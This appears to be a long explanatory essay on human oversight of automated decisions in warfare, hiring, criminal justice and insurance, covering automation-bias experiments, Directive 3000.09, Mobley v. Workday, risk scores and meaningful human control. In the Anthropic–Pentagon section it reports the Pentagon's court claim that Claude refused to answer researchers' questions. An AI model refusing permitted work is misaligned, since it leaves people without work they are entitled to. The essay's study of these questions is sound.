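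The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal conditions for an attack. The dispute remains open because the officers were anonymous and outsiders could not check the army's records. But both sides agree that a proper approval would require the analyst to examine evidence beyond the machine's output. An officer with 20 seconds cannot do that.

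### Experiments on deference

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could see advice from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. People also deferred more when the task was harder and when the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent.

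Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so those who knew a little about AI may have differed in other ways, such as being more enthusiastic about technology. The participants were also members of the public, with nothing at stake if they shot down the wrong plane. The result therefore does not show that a short course on AI would make officers worse at their jobs.

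Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a more upsetting task in two experiments also published in 2024. Participants briefly saw pictures, judged whether they showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially.

Neither experiment tested soldiers, who train with their equipment and can face a court martial. Still, training can encourage deference. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that the system worked largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

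### The American rule on human judgment

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and most new autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

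The word "appropriate" can be read in many ways. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. An officer might exercise appropriate judgment by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. This makes sense for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, because a person would react too slowly and anything approaching at twice the speed of sound is unlikely to be carrying civilians. It would be much harder to justify for a weapon that searched a city for a week.

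The directive is also limited to weapons, and Maven is not a weapon. At Minab, the missile carried out a person's order, so a rule limiting the missile's autonomy would not have helped.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The directive does not rule out fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked one of its suppliers, Anthropic, to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The talks failed, and the day before the war with Iran began, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from defence work. He made the designation formal four days later, on 3 March.

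The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on a model that may refuse to work in the middle of an operation. In court it cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would violate the company's terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic says that today's best AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it argued in court that the government was unlawfully punishing it for its views.

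So far each side has won once. A federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful under a statute that requires a bad motive on the company's part. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, by two votes to one, under another statute that in the majority's view requires no such motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but found the Pentagon's fear of interference reasonable, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposes. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

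Both sides apply something like premise 2b, that nobody should delegate to a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The Pentagon fears that Claude will not act when ordered to, and Anthropic fears what Claude will do if it acts alone. They also disagree about who should set the limits. One argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. But refusing to sell something for a purpose it considers unsafe does not put a supplier in charge of the army. The Pentagon could also have bought from someone else without barring its contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

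### The UN talks

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 1980 convention that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they again failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

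About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block the rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the failure to reach a binding agreement a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest. A Harpy that attacks only radars might remain legal under such rules.

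The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A treaty limited to weapons that attack without human approval would not cover software like Maven or Lavender as long as a person approves each target, however quickly.

### Responsibility for killing and fewer deaths

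The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that machines could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that a robot feels no fear or anger, and that it can hold its fire until it is sure of its target because it does not need to protect itself. He proposes an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack and blocks any that would break the laws of war. Arkin has good evidence that soldiers fall short of these laws. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

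The strength of this argument depends on whether machines can tell who is a civilian. An ethical governor cannot block an attack on a school if it has classified the school as a naval base. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The same article reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy. Machines and camouflage will probably both improve. Camouflage also weakens Albergotti's comparison of military AI with self-driving cars, because other drivers seldom try to deceive the car.

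Fewer errors per strike also need not mean fewer deaths, because better software may let an army make more strikes. Suppose an army that relies on people makes 300 strikes and gets 4% wrong, which is 12 strikes. With better software it gets only 2% wrong but makes 1,000 strikes, so 20 go wrong. Albergotti himself raises the danger of deadly errors at scale. A faster campaign may end some wars sooner, so the comparison should cover deaths over the whole war as well as accuracy per strike.

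Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, argues that responsibility is a relation between persons, in which those who use force can answer to the people it affects and regard them as human beings, not data points. She thinks that work on "responsible AI", which mostly concerns whether a system complies with the law, misses the point because a lawful act can still be wrong. In her view, people should ask whether what they are building makes the future more violent. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, agrees that machines cannot bear responsibility in war, since they cannot reflect on their reasons and act on that reflection. She thinks that states can bear responsibility, and worries that people who use AI will come to see themselves as less responsible.

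As with artillery, it may be enough that the person who uses the weapon can answer for the result, though Sparrow denies that anyone can if the weapon really makes its own choices. Schwarz could reply that an officer who fires at a set of coordinates may not be thinking of anyone as a human being. That fairly describes what happened at Minab, but her objection then applies to modern war in general and not especially to AI. And if a machine really did halve the number of civilians killed, it would be hard to justify rejecting it to the families of the people it would have saved on the grounds that somebody must be responsible.

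An army could perhaps use software to check targeting decisions and still leave those decisions to people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same position, and he gave the order to fire. It was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he would not let it make the decision, at least in ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he does not believe a machine can judge which.

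Some targeting experts want something similar for fixed targets, such as automatically checking every site against public maps and having a person investigate any mismatch. This check would not require an autonomous weapon, and it might well have identified the school. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform the planners used before Minab had already warned them that their intelligence was old, and they went ahead anyway.

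## Hiring and criminal justice

Software used in hiring and criminal justice compares each applicant or defendant with records of other people, or with a description of the ideal candidate, and produces a score or a recommendation. A recruiter or a judge then decides. Mistakes are hard to find in both fields because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, or whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. A judge usually hears lawyers argue about the defendant, while a recruiter may see only a list of applicants.

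### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a racially biased recommendation. The researchers recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom provided usable data, and asked them to choose three of five men for a job interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and earlier raters had found these four men's CVs about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes for each choice. They first chose without help, and then with recommendations that the researchers had set but presented as coming from an AI system.

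Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick either two White men or two from the other group. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Recommendations | Recommendations favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
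| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The moderate bias towards White candidates was realistic, since the researchers had measured it in three language models ranking similar CVs. Participants showed no racial preference when they chose without recommendations, so the recommendations seem to have introduced the bias. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor mostly followed them in some conditions. When the system recommended no White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than without advice.

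It was reasonable for participants to use a recommendation to choose three of four equally good candidates. The experiment did not test whether people would accept a worse candidate because a machine recommended him. A single shortlist of two White men and one Black man is unremarkable. The bias shows only when someone counts many shortlists, so a recruiter could read every CV carefully and approve each list without noticing it.

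The participants were not professional recruiters, though previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Many organisations also have people review AI hiring recommendations. In a survey cited by the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they never reject an applicant without human review.

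### A software company as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, according to the trial judge's summary of his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Lin, 2024). In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

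His surviving claims concern *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. An employer can be liable for this without intending it, unless the practice has a good enough justification. Workday replied that it only sells software. But federal job discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and an agent is legally someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control. If a company pays a recruitment firm to reject applicants for it, the firm is its agent.

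In July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent too, if Mobley's allegations are true. She reasoned that the software would be taking part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, not just applying the employer's criteria by rote. Using software to reject everyone without a driving licence, because the employer asked for one, would presumably not make the vendor an agent. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

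*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that an employer has the control over Workday that the definition requires, even though it cannot inspect Workday's formulas. The law requires only a right to control, even if the employer seldom uses it, and employers can switch features off, override results or end the contract. Similarly, a lawyer is her client's agent although the client does not direct her professional judgment. This is persuasive, but a customer can end its contract with almost any supplier, and that alone does not make the supplier an agent. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on Lin's other point, that the software takes part in deciding.

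Under this theory, the agent is Workday, and its software does not have to be a moral agent. If the theory succeeds, it will count against premise 4, because an applicant could hold Workday liable as well as the employer.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. HR Dive reports that in 2026 she also rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. In her latest ruling on the claims themselves, on 22 June 2026, she allowed claims under California law to proceed and held that under that law Workday would be liable for its own conduct, not for its customers', according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood).

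On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that no evidence shows that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not.

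So far, that last point rests on the applicants' own reports. If a proper comparison of rejection rates confirmed it, that would be strong evidence that the features were not the cause. The argument that recruiters make the decisions is weaker if they follow recommendations as closely as Wilson's participants did, though nobody has shown that Workday's customers do. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminates.

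### California's rule on firing

On 30 September 2026 California adopted a law on software that helps employers discipline or fire people. Its official text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, applies from 1 July 2027 and works as follows:

1. An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee.
2. If it relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, samples of work or interviews with witnesses.
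3. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
4. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact.
5. The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

If someone proves in a legal case that an employer used such a system to discipline an employee, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed these rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

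Corroborating a recommendation is more demanding than approving it, because the reviewer must look for support outside the recommendation. But the law only permits her to look beyond the data that produced it and does not require her to. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer for long gaps between scans that were caused by a broken scanner. A reviewer who checks the scan log will find every gap the system found. To learn about the scanner, she would have to talk to the packer or the packer's supervisor.

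The law also does not define "primarily", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer could claim that the system was only one of several factors, and courts will have to decide how much reliance is too much. The law does not cover hiring either, although a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The ninth applicant would therefore get no notice and no corroboration under the current law.

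### How a judge gets a risk score

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide within minutes whether to release the defendant until trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, calculates its scores by simply adding up points.

Its developers studied records of about 750,000 cases to see which facts predicted missed court dates and new arrests. They kept nine facts, including age, pending charges and earlier convictions, but not race. For the risk of missing court, a defendant gets:

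- 1 point for a charge that was already pending
- 1 point for any earlier conviction
- 2 points for one missed court date in the past two years, or 4 points for two or more
- 1 point for an older missed date

The total maps to a score from 1 to 6. A man with a pending charge, an old conviction and one missed court date last spring has 4 points, which gives him a score of 4. A separate score covers new arrests. The county uses its own table to turn the scores into a recommendation, such as release with monthly check-ins. The judge receives the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation before the hearing.

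Risk scores can treat groups unequally even if they leave out race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in one Florida county. Among people who were not later charged with a new crime, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups.

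Both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, police later arrest 60% of those rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk. If police arrest 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second, the score rated 750 people high risk in the first group and 250 in the second. Among people who were not arrested, it rated 300 of 500 high risk in the first group (60%), but only 100 of 700 in the second (14%). Unless prediction is perfect, when the groups' overall arrest rates differ, a score cannot have both the same arrest rate at each risk level and the same error rates across groups. The overall arrest rates may themselves reflect where police patrol.

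### What State v. Loomis required

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. A COMPAS report rated him a high risk, the judge mentioned it at sentencing, and Loomis got six years in prison. He appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he could not challenge it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016) but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The report must also warn the judge that:

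- the formula is secret
- the score describes groups and not individuals
- some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not design it for sentencing

The requirement to give independent reasons keeps the judge accountable, since the defendant can challenge those reasons even if he cannot challenge the formula. But a "high risk" score may make the other reasons more convincing to the judge without her realising it. She also cannot learn from the warnings how much less weight to give the score. The court allowed judges to use the score when considering whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, which is hard to separate from whether to send him to prison.

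### What prediction could achieve

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), made the best-known estimate of how much prediction could help judges. They trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would miss court. Judges had released about half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court.

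Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases more or less by chance. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and treated those the model rated riskiest as jailed, until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. Then they compared the results with the stricter judge's. This works because they knew how all the defendants released by the lenient judges had behaved.

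In the study's main simulation, using the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. Judges jailed about 26 of every 100 defendants, so a 41.9% reduction would mean jailing about 15.

One objection is that judges may care about things the model does not predict, such as whether a defendant would lose his job in jail, so a decision that looks like a poor prediction could still be a good one. New York law weakens this objection somewhat, because it told judges to consider only the risk of flight. A more practical objection is that the simulation lets the model decide alone, whereas real courts give the score to a judge. Courts can also reduce missed court dates without jailing anyone. In a later New York experiment, text message reminders cut them by about a fifth.

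### What judges did with the scores

Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial covered nearly 1,900 cases, and the judge received the assessment in a randomly chosen share of them. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis of the same trial found that the assessment did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following its recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the judge to decide. These results are compatible with those of Kleinberg and colleagues, whose model may predict much better than a sum of points, but they are a reason not to assume that every score is more accurate than a judge.

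Virginia introduced a risk score for judges to use when sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

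Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges often treat it as a reason for leniency because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. A judge who overrides the score for that reason is pursuing an aim that the score leaves out, not making a mistake about risk, and she can defend that aim to the defendant and the victim. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors by overlooking this.

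Other overrides are harder to defend. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and recommended release without cash bail for most defendants. Stevenson found that the law led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants.

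Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied whether judges improved accuracy when they overrode an algorithm in bail cases. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to react less to striking recent events. A court that banned overrides would lose these judges' contribution, but it would be wrong to praise every override as independent judgment, because most are errors.

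Human overrides can also correct a system's errors. In a 2020 study of child protection in Pennsylvania, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a technical fault had given call workers some wrong risk scores. The workers could see other information about each family, and they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong.

### Why judges overrode and the participants followed

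Premise 5, that approvers defer to the system, is too broad. Wilson's participants closely followed biased recommendations, but judges in Virginia, Kentucky and Wisconsin often did not defer to the systems they used.

The participants had no strong reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. A judge may have several reasons to favor one decision over another, since lawyers on both sides supply them and she has her own views about youth and blame. Participants were also given names to pick, whereas a risk score of 4 out of 6 leaves a judge to decide how much risk is acceptable. And a judge may be named in the newspapers if someone she releases then kills, while few people notice a needless detention. That gives her a reason, though not a good one, to override lenient recommendations.

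The contrast is also partly between an experiment and real work. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test, and the more often a manager did so, the sooner that manager's hires left. So real recruiters do not always defer to a test, and when they overrule it, they may have the same problem as most of the bail judges.

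### Language models as judges

Unlike a risk score, which estimates one thing about a defendant, a language model can read the whole case and write a judgment. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested GPT-4o, a model since superseded, with an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used an appeal in a war crimes case, and varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent.

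The judges responded to sympathy but hardly to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had, and Posner and Saran could not get it to behave like the judges by changing its instructions. In a second study, published in 2026, they gave GPT-5 a dispute about which state's law governs a car accident. It reached the legally correct result every time, compared with about half the time for 61 federal judges.

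This is encouraging if judges should simply apply the law. But in some versions of the accident case the law was a flexible standard, which leaves a judge room to disagree, so not every departure was clearly an error. The judges who responded to sympathy may have noticed that a rule would work unjustly, or they may have shown favouritism, and the experiments cannot distinguish the two. The experiments also do not show that language models ignore irrelevant features in general, since older models often changed their verdicts on everyday quarrels when someone retold the story. Models may be more consistent when they apply a clear legal rule than when they rely on ordinary morality.

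Some parties already let AI draft the decision in their dispute. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no witnesses, if both sides agree to use it. The system summarises their claims, the parties check the summary for accuracy, and the system then drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and may change it before issuing the award.

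This is a much easier case than sentencing, because the parties chose the procedure and are arguing about money. Their consent also partly answers Susienka's worry about respect, since a builder who chose a cheap, quick decision has not been denied a hearing he wanted. If he loses, he can still reasonably expect the human arbitrator to explain why. Like the Nevada referee, she can do that only if she has read more than the draft.

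## What human oversight needs in order to work

An arbitrator who has read only the software's draft cannot explain the award to a builder who loses, and she is just as poorly placed to notice errors in the draft. Premise 5 is that approvers defer to the system, although many also reject good advice. An approver's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones depends partly on her and partly on what her employer gives her.

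### Six conditions

Suppose the insurer hires a reviewer to approve Cora's recommendations before they reach customers. To catch mistakes like the misread date in the physiotherapy claim, the reviewer needs information that does not come from Cora, enough time and competence to judge a claim, the authority to refuse a recommendation, an employer who does not penalise her for refusing, and feedback on errors.

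If the reviewer sees only Cora's summary, she will read that the injury is older than the policy, and nothing else in the summary will contradict that. The true date is in the accident report, so an extra hour with the summary or a second reviewer reading it would not reveal the error.

A reviewer with the whole file still has to understand it. She needs to know enough about injuries and policies to reach a view without Cora, and preferably to know which mistakes Cora tends to make. Her skills can fade if Cora does most of the assessing, as may have happened to the Polish doctors who used AI during colonoscopies.

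She lacks authority if she can only send a doubtful claim back to Cora. She still does not have enough authority if she can overturn single claims but cannot get anyone to stop Cora after finding the same mistake in thirty files. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that somebody must have the power to suspend a system. It also argues that a reviewer without information, expertise, time or institutional support may satisfy a rule on paper without being able to challenge anything.

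A reviewer's authority to refuse a claim is worth little if using it makes her job harder. Her manager may ask her to justify every refusal but never an approval, or rank reviewers by how many files they close. Either practice would give her a reason to approve a claim she doubts, even if nobody tells her to.

Finally, a reviewer who never hears which denials customers later got overturned cannot learn which recommendations to distrust. A skilled reviewer can work without this feedback for a while, but she still needs independent information to do more than guess.

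### Forty-eight seconds per claim

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025). Suppose the insurer gives the reviewer 600 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, she has 48 seconds for each.

If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, she reviews 12 wrong ones a day. If she catches a quarter of them, she stops three. The other nine reach customers with her signature, and the insurer can truthfully say that a person approved every decision.

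She may also overturn recommendations that were right. If she does this to 1% of the 588 sound ones, she adds about six mistakes, which brings the total to 15, compared with 12 without review. To reduce the total, she would have to overturn fewer than three sound recommendations a day, or about one in 200. But some mistakes do more harm than others. If she tends to pay claims that Cora rightly refused, the insurer loses some money, whereas a patient who wrongly loses treatment may never recover properly. A reviewer who adds six mistakes of the first kind and prevents three of the second is worth having, even though the total rises.

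At six minutes per file, the work would take 60 hours a day, or seven and a half full-time reviewers, and the insurer may have bought Cora to avoid paying them.

### Better than a person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a broader picture of what approvers contribute. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses the differences between them as *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

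Combinations of people and AI systems did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In over 95% of these combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, so most participants were in roughly the reviewer's position.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI system was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving it alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments shows the difference clearly, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks:

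| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people and the AI system made independent errors, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. Someone who always knew which to trust could have reached those figures. People came close with the birds but fell far short with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on their own opinion. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the condition of competence well.

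Organisations have most reason to use an AI system where it outperforms their staff, but that is also where their staff seem least able to correct it.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. In the run of 26 October 2026, combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, since most experiments never tested the AI system alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves, so the exact numbers may change, but the pattern is the same as in 2024, and the studies are almost entirely different.

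These are averages, and they mostly treat all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in their earlier analysis that it may still be worth including people if they prevent rare and very costly errors. Premise 5 therefore needs a revision:

*5a. A human approver improves a system's decisions only if she can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, and many approvers lack the information, time, competence or freedom to do so.*

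Premise 5a is a reason to doubt that a signature makes delegation safe, but it does not show whether a particular hospital or insurer could give its approvers what they need.

### Moral crumple zones

An approver who catches few mistakes can still be useful to her employer, because she can be blamed for the ones she misses. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this role after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A person in a moral crumple zone has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

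One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and more water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank was full, they thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

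Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse. But the designers had left out the gauge, and the managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. As Elish argues, focusing on the operators hid what the designers and managers had done.

Some people who take the blame are partly at fault, rather than moral crumple zones. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have watched the road, so she deserves some blame. But her fault also drew attention away from other people's decisions. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

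The six conditions help separate the two kinds of case. If the insurer's reviewer had six minutes and the accident report, and approved the denial without opening the report, the woman can fairly blame the reviewer. If the reviewer had 48 seconds and a summary, most of the blame belongs to whoever set her quota.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Moral crumple zones can arise by accident, but Green thinks that well-meaning rules also create them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies from around the world and argues roughly as follows:

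1. Governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate or unfair.
2. To prevent harm, policies require a person to oversee the algorithm's decisions.
3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. So the policies leave the algorithm's faults in place.
5. They also make the algorithm look safe, which makes it easier to adopt, and they let agencies and vendors blame the overseer when it does harm.

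On this view, a rule requiring oversight can be worse than no rule, because without it the agency might have had to defend the algorithm itself. The argument is timely because, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

Step 3 is too strong if it means that nobody can oversee an algorithm. The call workers in Pennsylvania gave less weight to faulty risk scores, and a tenth of the bail judges did better than the algorithm they overrode. Green's proposal can accommodate these exceptions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, present evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. An agency whose reviewers catch mistakes could show this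 with test results. Public review is a weaker safeguard, because voters may approve a system that harms a group they dislike.

### Meaningful human control

If approval is not enough for control, something else has to be. The idea of *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it attracted wide support before anyone had said precisely what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to define it. They point out that someone can be in the loop and have no more to do than press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions:

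- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation, who is in a position to understand what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

The conditions extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility to acts that a person carries out through a machine.

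The hospital's triage model failed the tracking condition when it sent the man with back pain home. The hospital uses triage to find patients in danger, but neither the model nor the rule about the notes made the decision respond to the word "tearing". The model may have satisfied the tracing condition, if a manager understood how it worked and what the rule would lead nurses to miss. A nurse's confirmation made no difference to whether either condition was met. A system could satisfy both conditions without anyone approving each decision, as an automatic lift arguably does.

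This seems a better account of control than one that counts signatures, but the tracking condition is hard to apply. Every system misses some relevant facts, so someone has to decide how many it may miss. People also disagree about which reasons count. If the insurer mainly wants to save money, a model that refuses valid claims responds to its wishes perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could correctly answer that saving money is not a moral reason, but the insurer will describe its aim as keeping premiums low for everyone.

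### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves every decision.

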